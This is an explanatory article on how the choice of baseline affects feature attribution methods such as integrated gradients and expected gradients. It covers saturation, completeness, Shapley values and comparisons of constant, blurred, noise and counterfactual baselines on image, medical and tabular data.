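# Choosing baselines for feature attribution: ablation tests, and whether an explanation should follow the model or the data

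## What feature attribution computes and why it needs a baseline

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input raised or lowered that output. Features are the individual values in the input, such as the pixel values in a photograph or the age, weight and blood pressure in a patient's record. Engineers and scientists use the scores to check what a model relies on, and for images they usually draw them as a map over the picture. Many methods compute the scores by comparing the input with a baseline, which is a second input, or a set of inputs, that stands for "feature missing". Different baselines can give quite different scores for the same model and the same photograph.

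Image classifiers are a common test case because anyone can compare the attribution map with the picture. GoogLeNet, an early deep network for recognising objects, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. It computes one score, called a logit, for each of 1,000 object classes, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The function $f$ maps the pixels to the logit of one class, such as "goldfinch". An attribution method takes $f$ and an image $x$ and returns a score for each feature $i$. A large positive score means the feature raised the goldfinch logit, a large negative score means it lowered the logit, and a score near zero means it made little difference.

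Saying that a pixel raised the logit is incomplete without a comparison. A pixel always has some value, so its effect can only be the effect of having that value instead of another.

### Why not just use the gradient?

The problem is easy to miss in a linear model, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to get its contribution. In a deep network, the closest equivalent of the coefficients is the gradient, the list of slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$ that give the change in the output for a tiny change in each feature. Every deep-learning library can compute gradients quickly, and they need no baseline.

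Gradients can also mislead badly. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which has slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this function, written as a one-unit network, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, with the input $x = 2$. The slope there is 0, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit. But $x$ is the only feature, and at $x = 0$ the output would have been 0 instead of 1. The gradient correctly shows that small changes to $x$ have no effect at $x = 2$, but it doesn't explain how the output reached 1.

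This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. The same three researchers, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, had measured it a year earlier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and scaled each one from black up to full brightness while recording GoogLeNet's output for its top class. The output flattened for all thirty, and for most of them it had flattened by about a fifth of full brightness. The logits, which are the scores before softmax is applied, flattened too, so the way softmax squashes large scores does not fully explain the saturation.

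Sundararajan and colleagues also examined one photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network used those regions in some way that people would not expect, they set the regions to black and ran the image again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the network did not need them. On the blacked-out image, the high gradients still fell mostly outside the camera. This is a single picture, but they found similar failures in others. Even this check needed a stand-in for absence, because it showed that the regions were irrelevant *compared with black*.

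### Integrated gradients

The remedy in both papers is to measure the slope all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and not only at the end. The method is called integrated gradients, and its score for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ blends the baseline and the input. It equals the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the input at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the blends in between are the same photograph at increasing brightness. The fraction is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at one of these blends. Since $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope along the path. The feature's score is this average multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's change from baseline to input.

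For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ with baseline 0, the blend is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 1/2. The distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output.

That match is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

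To prove this, let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's output at the blend for $\alpha$. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the sum gives the sum of the scores.

Completeness puts the scores in the units of the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives this as the property's purpose, since it makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. For example, completeness let Sundararajan and colleagues report that, in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026), which uses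 a neural network to detect structures in the solar wind, cites completeness as a reason for preferring integrated gradients to plain gradients.

Completeness fixes only the total of the scores. Any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$ satisfies it, but different paths divide the total differently among the features. The argument for the straight line is that, among path methods, only it always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Completeness also holds for *every* baseline, so it cannot help anyone choose one.

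What it can do is catch bad arithmetic. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a deep network, so in practice a program takes $m$ evenly spaced blends and averages the slopes:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With $m = 1$ the sum uses only the slope at the input, so the score for $\min(x, 1)$ is again 0. Five steps give 0.8 and 101 steps give 0.99, close to the correct score of 1. For a real network, the correct individual scores are unknown, but we can compute their total, $f(x) - f(x')$, by running the model on the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise checking that the scores add up to this difference and raising $m$ if they do not. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed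 100 to 1,000. Individual scores can still be wrong when the sum is close, because errors of opposite sign cancel.

### Does the path really solve saturation?

Integrated gradients only partly solves the problem of saturation. Much of its score can come from the flat stretch of the path, where the output barely changes, rather than from the steep stretch near the baseline, as the usual account holds. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested this on 2,500 ImageNet images with an all-zero baseline. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise. On the Inception-v3 network, that point came 28% of the way along on average. The flat stretch after it accounted for only a tenth of the total change, but its scores were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the steep stretch.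 On two other networks the ratio was about 1.8.

This is consistent with completeness. The individual slopes on the flat stretch are well away from zero, but their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so the stretch adds little to the total even though it contributes a great deal to the map. The maps from the flat stretch were also visibly noisier. Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output along the path before trusting the result, which seems sensible and takes almost no work.

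Computing attribution scores on the probability instead of the logit adds further saturation, because the softmax function multiplies the slope of the class's own logit by $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the class's probability. This factor is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses the logit for this reason, in a model that ends with the closely related sigmoid function.

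### One prediction, two baselines

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, so its attributions depend on $x'$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a small example without noise or approximation. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and take the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1.

The path from the baseline $(0, 0)$ runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on this path and averages 1/2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Both features change by 1, so each gets an attribution of 1/2.

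From the baseline $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ does not change, so its score is 0. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which is 1 along the whole path, so $x_2$ gets a score of 1.

The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and so is the total, which is 1 because the output is 0 at both baselines. A lamp wired through two switches in a row, both now on, shows the same effect. The switches share the credit for the light if the comparison is with both off, but the second gets all of it if the first was already on. Neither answer is a mistake, and checking the total can't distinguish them.

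One can see this as a strength. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked, but warns that a baseline the physical system never reaches, such as an average of many weather-like states, may cause trouble. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, still describes the choice of baseline as a recurring challenge that can change an explanation qualitatively. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, ran the method twice, once from a silent signal and once from random noise.

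The original advice, from Sundararajan and colleagues, was to choose a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself and the baseline can be ignored. They added that the baseline should carry no signal, since one can build an image that looks like a microscope and still scores zero for "elephant". For object recognition, they considered a black image a natural choice.

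The near-zero condition can fail in practice. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed an all-black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, and it still returned boxes and class scores. They conclude that the black image should still be the baseline, with the model's output for it treated as the zero point. This is a good argument for comparing every score with the baseline's score. Their argument for choosing black, that zero is the implicit starting point of pixel values, is less convincing because it assumes that a pixel value of 0 means a feature is absent.

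### Players can leave a game, features cannot leave a model

The idea of a missing feature comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players create value together and how to share it out. The central tool is the Shapley value, which, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A game in this sense is a table $v$ that lists what every possible group of players, or coalition, can earn. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and note how much the group's earnings rise when player $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. With $n$ players in the set $N$, the formula is

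$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. If two players earn 1 together and nothing apart, whoever arrives second adds the whole 1. Each player arrives second half the time, so each gets 1/2. Integrated gradients gave the same result for $x_1 x_2$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$.

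Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are related. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows the link by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps and treating each step as a player. As the steps shrink, the path traced by adding them in random order approaches a straight line, and for a smooth model the Shapley value approaches integrated gradients. When the players are whole features, the two methods can give different attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each feature.

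Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that shares out the full earnings, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and adds up correctly when two games are combined. People often cite this uniqueness as the reason to use it on models, but the theorem assumes that the table $v$ is already given. A game comes with this table, because a player can stay at home and the others' earnings are still defined. A classifier doesn't, because it needs all 150,528 input numbers and can't accept a photograph with a pixel missing. Someone has to choose what to put in place of a missing pixel, and that choice determines the table.

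The simplest option is to replace the missing features with baseline values, so that $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their own values and all others take the baseline's. Another is to draw the missing values at random, either conditioned on the values that remain or independently of them. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several such choices, find that they give very different scores, and conclude that the uniqueness result therefore does not single out one set of scores. The choice also matters for methods that don't use Shapley values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods all simulate removing features, and that how they do so is one of the three choices that distinguish them.

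Missingness is the question of what it means for a feature to be absent from a model that always expects a full input. (Some papers use the word for a narrower rule, that a feature equal to its baseline must get a score of zero.) Using zero to represent an absent feature is often a poor choice. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from a medical record and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is all zeros and a patient's blood sugar is 0, the distance $x_i - x'_i$ is 0, so blood sugar gets a score of exactly 0, although a reading of 0 would be fatal. A healthy reading would probably get a large negative score for risk, because it is compared with a reading nobody could survive. If the hospital had rescaled its data so that 0 meant the average reading, the same all-zeros baseline would have given a reasonable comparison.

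### The 2020 article

The blood-sugar example comes from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), published in Distill. Researchers had already applied integrated gradients to retinal scans and electrocardiograms, but had done little work on how much the baseline mattered. Sturmfels et al. ask how sensitive the method is to the baseline, why a black image should count as a natural baseline, and what the alternatives are.

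Its test case is Inception V4, a later relative of GoogLeNet that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and gets over 80% of them right on its first guess. Sturmfels and colleagues downloaded a trained copy and computed integrated gradients with 500 steps, enough for the sum of the scores to visibly converge to the value that completeness requires. They illustrate each baseline on four photographs from the validation set that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. To draw a map, they add up each pixel's three colour scores, take the absolute value, and cap the top 1% of values so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest too dim to see. A bright pixel may therefore have counted for or against the class.

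Four photographs can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, as the article acknowledges. The problem appears in its first figure, where the map for a goldfinch highlights the green background and the map for a killer whale leaves the black parts of the whale dark.

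## Single baselines: constant colours, maximum distance, blur and noise

The black parts of the killer whale stay dark in the map because the baseline was also black. The factor $x_i - x'_i$, the input minus the baseline, is zero for a black pixel, as it was for the blood-sugar reading of 0, so the pixel scores zero however much the network relies on it.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares constant colours with four alternatives: the image farthest from the input, a blurred copy of the input, and two kinds of random noise. The table below gives the factor for three grey pixels in an imagined photograph of a killer whale, with brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The dark pixel is in the middle of the whale's back, the mid-grey pixel is in an overcast sky, and the bright pixel is in the small white patch near the eye.

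| Baseline | Baseline value at the pixel | Dark (0.05) | Mid-grey (0.50) | Bright (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| White | 1 | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Maximum distance | 0 or 1, whichever is farther | −0.95 | ±0.50 | 0.95 |
| Blur | Local average (here 0.07, 0.50, 0.30) | −0.02 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Uniform noise | Any value from 0 to 1 (here 0.62, 0.48, 0.91) | −0.57 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
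| Gaussian noise | Pixel plus noise (here 0.15, 0.25, 0.96) | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

The score is the factor multiplied by the average slope, which also changes with the baseline because the path runs through different images. But when the factor is close to zero, the score usually is too, whatever the slope.

### Constant colours

With a black baseline, the bright pixel's factor is 19 times the dark pixel's. If the output were equally sensitive to both pixels along the path, the bright pixel would appear 19 times as important in the map. A white baseline reverses the ratio, and a mid-grey one removes the sky from the map. Sturmfels and colleagues let readers of their article pick the baseline colour from a segmented photograph, and pixels of the chosen colour disappear from the map even when they belong to the main object.

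In a colour photograph, this happens separately in each channel. A pure red pixel has no green or blue, so with a black baseline only its red value can receive attribution, even if the lack of green and blue is what identifies the object. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the attributions of the values that differ from the baseline still add up to the full change in the model's output.

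Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, found the same weakness on ImageNet, where integrated gradients from a black image did visibly worse when many of the important pixels were black. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) adds that a black image shifts the overall brightness far from that of normal photographs. That paper codes black as −1. In data scaled from −1 to 1, a "zero baseline" is mid-grey rather than black.

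### When no credit is the right answer

A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets no attribution. This is defensible, because attribution divides up the change in output between the two, and that feature cannot have produced any of the change. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the inventors of integrated gradients acknowledged this effect, and that it is central to what a baseline means, since a method should not highlight missing features.

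The defence works when the baseline value really does stand for absence. In a model that classifies documents by counting words, a count of 0 means that the word does not occur, and giving no credit to the thousands of words that are not in the document is usually what the reader wants. (Usually, because an absence can be informative. A spam filter might rely on the recipient's name being missing, and a baseline of zeros can never show that.)

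It also works when the user has a particular comparison in mind. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reran integrated gradients on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection whose state circles around two lobes, with the long-run average state as the baseline. The scores then explain why a forecast differs from the forecast for average conditions, and a variable at its average value should score zero. The paper concludes that an "important" variable may just be the one farthest from the chosen baseline.

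The defence fails when the baseline value also occurs as an ordinary value in the data. For example, a network can use a killer whale's black skin to recognise it. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, give a tabular example in which a feature's four categories are coded 0, 1, 2 and 3. A baseline of zeros then compares every record with the category coded 0, not with a missing value.

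### The maximum-distance image

One way to avoid the blindness is to use the maximum-distance baseline, which no pixel matches. This is the image within the valid pixel range that is farthest from the input in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. Where an input value is below the midpoint of the range, the baseline takes the maximum, and where it is above, the baseline takes zero. The input-minus-baseline factor is then always at least half the range in magnitude.

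The maximum-distance baseline looks like a harsh photographic negative of the original image. The whale's back turns white, its white patch turns black, and the outline stays where it was. Sturmfels and colleagues reject it as a model of missingness because it contains a lot of information about the original, so the scores no longer compare the photograph with a lack of information.

The rule can also give opposite baselines to neighbouring pixels that look identical. If their values are 0.49 and 0.51, the first gets a baseline of 1 and the second a baseline of 0, so their factors are −0.51 and 0.51. If the output has a similar slope for both, the map gives them attributions of about the same size but opposite sign, for a reason unrelated to the picture.

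### Blur

The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving nearer pixels more weight. A parameter $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur. The idea goes back to Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who in 2017 explained classifiers by searching for the smallest deletion from an image that would change the prediction. They argued that blurring was one natural way to delete a region. They also discussed noise, and Sturmfels and colleagues took both ideas from them.

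Blur fits the everyday sense of missing information quite well, since a person looking at a blurred photograph can't make out the details. But it removes only the details. The factor is now the pixel minus its local average, which photo-editing software also uses to find and sharpen edges. In a flat region the pixel and the average are almost equal, so the factor is close to zero whatever the colour. In the table, the factor is −0.02 in the middle of the whale's back and 0 in the sky, but 0.65 in the small white patch, which is surrounded by black skin.

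Replacing a constant-colour baseline with a blurred one avoids missing the contribution of pixels that match the constant colour, but it misses nearly all of the contribution of smooth areas. This makes it a poor choice for a picture of a whale, whose back is a large smooth area. A wider blur helps because it averages over more of the surroundings, but an object that fills most of the frame will still resemble its own average.

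In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a related pattern in Blur IG, whose scores gathered along the outlines of objects. Blur IG reaches the input by gradually sharpening a blurred copy instead of following a straight line.

Blur also keeps the large shapes and colours. If the network still recognises the blurred whale, $f(x')$ is high, so the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, which the scores must sum to by completeness, is small.

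### One draw of noise

Uniform noise picks every pixel value at random from the valid range. It has no shapes and copies nothing from the photograph, so it is a better candidate for "no information" than a negative or a blur. But some of the random values fall close to the input by chance. For most pixels, about one draw in ten lands within 0.05 of the input's value. In an image with 150,528 values, that leaves roughly 15,000 with a factor near zero, scattered at random over the picture. In the table, the random value for the bright pixel is 0.91, so its factor is 0.04, compared with 0.95 against black. Another draw would miss different pixels, so the obvious fix is to average over many draws.

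The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues took the noise distribution from SmoothGrad, a method that averages attribution maps over noisy copies of an image. Because the noise is centred on the input, small differences are the most likely, and the baseline matches the input more often than uniform noise does. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the value used for the table, about a fifth of the draws fall within 0.05 of the input.

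At that setting the baseline is the same photograph with heavy grain, and it is hard to call anything in it missing. Raising the standard deviation helps. Sturmfels and colleagues keep the noise within the valid pixel range, so the baseline approaches uniform noise as the standard deviation grows.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* centres the noise on zero rather than on the photograph, so the noise is independent of the input. The paper checks methods that build their baselines with generative flows, models that turn random noise into realistic images. It hypothesises that these methods benefit mainly from avoiding a black baseline, so it removes the generator and keeps only the noise.

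### How much the choice changes a score on ImageNet

These arguments concern single pixels and don't show how much the baseline matters for a whole map. In May 2026 Kim and colleagues measured this with DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion scores.

To compute it, rank the pixels of an image by their attribution scores and choose a fraction $\delta$. In one copy of the image, replace the lowest-ranked fraction $\delta$ of the pixels; call this copy $x^{\text{keep}}_\delta$. In another, $x^{\text{lose}}_\delta$, replace the highest-ranked fraction $\delta$. If the ranking is good, the model's output for the class should stay high on the first copy and fall quickly on the second. DiffID is the gap between the two, averaged over all fractions:

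$$\mathrm{DiffID} = \int_0^1 \Big[f\big(x^{\text{keep}}_\delta\big) - f\big(x^{\text{lose}}_\delta\big)\Big]\,d\delta .$$

Higher scores are better, and a random ranking should score about zero. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the score, reported 0.227 for both insertion and deletion when they ranked pixels at random for the VGG-16 network. They subtract one from the other because both copies contain the same number of replaced pixels, so some of the damage caused merely by altering an image should cancel, though they accept that not all of it does.

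In their version, they replace pixels with a mean value instead of black, because blacking out pixels creates sharp artificial edges that can affect the output. Kim and colleagues adopt the score but do not state which replacement value they used, which is an awkward omission in a comparison of baselines.

Kim and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images on ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, with three baselines and three methods. Two of the methods, guided IG and spectral IG, are variants of integrated gradients that follow different paths. Guided IG changes the features with the smallest slopes first. Spectral IG, their own method, brings in large-scale structure before fine detail.

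| Method | Zero (black) | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline from black to blur nearly doubles the score of plain integrated gradients, with the network, images and method unchanged. Kim and colleagues present the table as evidence that their path is robust to the baseline, and the table supports this, since the score of spectral IG varies by only 0.03.

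Spectral IG leads integrated gradients by 0.189 from a black baseline but by only 0.010 from a blurred one, where guided IG falls behind integrated gradients. On these images, starting from a baseline other than black gives much of the apparent benefit of a better path. Papers that propose new paths often compare them only from a black image, which probably exaggerates the new paths' advantage.

I would not conclude from this that blur is the best baseline.

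This result comes from one network and 500 images, and scores of this kind also depend on the replacement value, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines in detail. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines for a variant of the method and found less consistent results. On EVA-02, a large vision network, blur had a worse deletion score than a baseline of zeros (0.564 against 0.537, lower is better) but a better score on another measure, AIC (0.911 against 0.891, higher is better). The baseline's effect on the stability of the maps varied between networks with no consistent pattern.

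### Tabular data

Tabular data raise the same problem. Haug and colleagues tested baselines on five datasets: sensor readings from people doing six physical activities, credit card transactions, crime in US communities, spam emails, and the COMPAS records used to study predictions of reoffending. They ran integrated gradients and three other attribution methods, two of which estimate Shapley values. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scored features with random noise and measured the drop in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A steep drop suggests that the model relied on those features.

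No baseline was best throughout. Averaged over the datasets, constant baselines, blurred baselines, Gaussian baselines and one based on a sample of the training data were competitive. Uniform noise and maximum distance were the weakest, and often did little or no better than a random baseline. On the card transactions, where 99.8% of the records belong to one class, all the baselines did equally well.

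The poor result for uniform noise is surprising because this baseline did well on images in the 2020 article. Haug and colleagues suggest that values drawn evenly across a feature's range can make records unlike any in the data, and that the maximum-distance baseline may pick an outlier. They propose that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data, but leave detailed analysis to later work.

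Two details of the set-up help explain why some baselines did well. Haug and colleagues rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so zero is an average value in their data and a reasonable reference. Blur has no obvious meaning in a table, where the order of the columns is arbitrary, so they blurred each record under 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results. This averaging pushes the blurred baseline towards a constant, and it performed almost identically to the constant baseline.

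### A healthy version of the same patient

In some medical data, disease shows up as a missing signal. Manometry records pressure along the gullet as a patient swallows, and in some disorders the normal wave of pressure is absent. The diseased part of the recording is then close to zero, which matches a baseline of zeros, so it gets little or no credit even though a doctor would look there.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose using a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the baseline. The baseline should be a plausible scan, be close to the input, and give a near-neutral model logit for the disease, a requirement they call semantic missingness. Such an image is a counterfactual, meaning it shows how the scan might have looked without the disease.

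Their first proposition concerns a perfect counterfactual, $\mathrm{CF}^*$, which differs from the input only in a set $S$ of diseased pixels. Integrated gradients then gives zero to every pixel outside $S$, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there. By completeness, the scores inside $S$ add up to $f(x) - f(\mathrm{CF}^*)$. The same factor hid the whale's skin, but here it is useful because it restricts the attribution to diseased pixels.

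It also means that the clean map comes from the baseline as much as from the model. Suppose a classifier reports disease only when a scan shows a tumour *and* carries a particular hospital's marker. Removing the tumour alone makes the prediction neutral, so the counterfactual keeps the marker. The marker then gets a score of zero, although the prediction depends on it. The product $x_1 x_2$ behaved the same way with the baseline $(1, 0)$.

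Real counterfactuals are imperfect, and the second proposition limits how much this can matter. For any baseline $b$,

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; \mathrm{CF}^*)\|_2 \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\|x - \mathrm{CF}^*\|_2 + G_\infty\Big)\,\|b - \mathrm{CF}^*\|_2 .$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from one image to another, and $G_\infty$ is the largest slope along the paths. Moving the baseline changes the scores in two ways, and each gives one term. First, it shifts the path, which changes the average slopes. This shift shrinks linearly to zero at the input, so it averages half the distance between the baselines, which gives the factor $L/2$. Second, it changes $x_i - b_i$ by at most the distance between the baselines, and this change is multiplied by a slope no larger than $G_\infty$.

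The bound is a worst case, so a closer baseline can still have a larger actual error even though its maximum error is smaller. The proof also assumes that gradients change smoothly, which they don't in networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.

Geiger and colleagues therefore tested the idea on data where they knew the right answer. They took healthy brain scans, implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of them, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The original of each altered scan is then an exact counterfactual. The maps gradually got worse as they moved the baseline from that original, through their generated versions, towards all zeros.

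For real patients, they generated the healthy version in two ways. The first compresses the scan into a short code with a variational autoencoder (VAE), adjusts the code until the classifier's output moves towards healthy, and decodes it. The second adds noise to the scan, then removes the noise with a diffusion model steered towards healthy images. The diffusion model does not use the classifier, which addresses the concern that the classifier is helping to produce its own explanation.

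The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

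The counterfactuals do best overall, although on chest X-rays a plain blur beats the VAE version. Scans of other healthy people are a poor substitute, with a single random one leaving between 75% and 94% of the attribution outside the marked region. Subtracting the counterfactual from the scan and using the difference as the map also does poorly, leaving at least 87% outside. Even with the best baseline, more than half of the attribution lies outside the region in every dataset, including 85% on chest X-rays.

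The only limitation that Geiger and colleagues state is the extra computation, but one of their checks suggests a larger one. They took the map from the zeros baseline, erased every score outside the marked region, and replaced pixels in the order that this map ranked them. If the classifier relied mainly on the marked region, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not do so consistently. Either the classifier uses information from elsewhere in the scan, or the replaced pixels distorted the scan so much that the test was unreliable. Geiger and colleagues could not tell which, and stopped treating such tests as a measure of quality for their purpose. If the classifier does use information from elsewhere, a map confined to the marked region shows the disease well but misrepresents what the classifier relies on.

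## Averaging over many baselines

Using a healthy version of a scan as the baseline requires a generator and a clear idea of what "healthy" means, and most photographs have no healthy version. It is simpler to compute integrated gradients from many baselines and average the results, which also fixes the problem with the random-noise baseline.

### From integrated gradients to expected gradients

Let $D$ be a distribution of baselines, such as uniform noise or the photographs in a training set. We want the average of $\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')$ over baselines $x'$ from $D$. The integral in integrated gradients is itself an average over blends, and picking the blend at random gives the same mean, so the two averages merge into one:

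$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws, and $U(0,1)$ means that every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced this method as expected gradients. A program estimates it by repeating four steps $k$ times and averaging the results:

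1. Draw a baseline from $D$.
2. Draw $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Blend the baseline and the input in that proportion, and compute the gradient of the output there.
4. Multiply each feature's slope by its input value minus its baseline value.

Averaged scores satisfy a version of completeness in which they sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x')]$, the output at the input minus the *average* output over the baselines. This can change what the scores explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers an analyst who wants to know why two runs of a financial forecast differ. With the first run as the only baseline, the scores add up to that difference. With a range of plausible runs as baselines, they add up to the gap from an average forecast, which may not be what the analyst wanted to know.

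Erion and colleagues needed attributions that were fast enough to compute during training, because they add a penalty to the training objective for unwanted attribution patterns, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients would need hundreds of extra gradient computations at every step, and they cite an earlier project in which it made training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, a single random baseline was enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. A map of one photograph needs many samples, since there are no training steps to average over.

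Erion and colleagues also compared the two methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether a method finds the features that matter. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, usually by less than 5%. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test treats the measures as independent, and they aren't, because all 18 evaluate the same scores on the same data.

### Why it converges more slowly

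Integrated gradients samples one path at evenly spaced points. Expected gradients samples both paths and points at random, so its average converges slowly. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rates. The error of an evenly spaced sum shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ for a smooth model, where $m$ is the number of gradient evaluations, while that of a random average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many evaluations with even spacing and a hundred times as many with random sampling.

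The difference appears even in a linear model. The slope is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients is exact after one step. But with uniform noise as the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ still varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. After 500 draws, its average is typically off by about 0.013. For a pixel with brightness 0.55, the correct average is 0.05, so this error changes the pixel's score by about a quarter.

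Sturmfels and colleagues saw that, with the same number of samples, the sums of the scores approached the value that completeness requires more slowly with many baselines than with one. They leave it to the user to decide whether avoiding blindness to one colour justifies the slower convergence.

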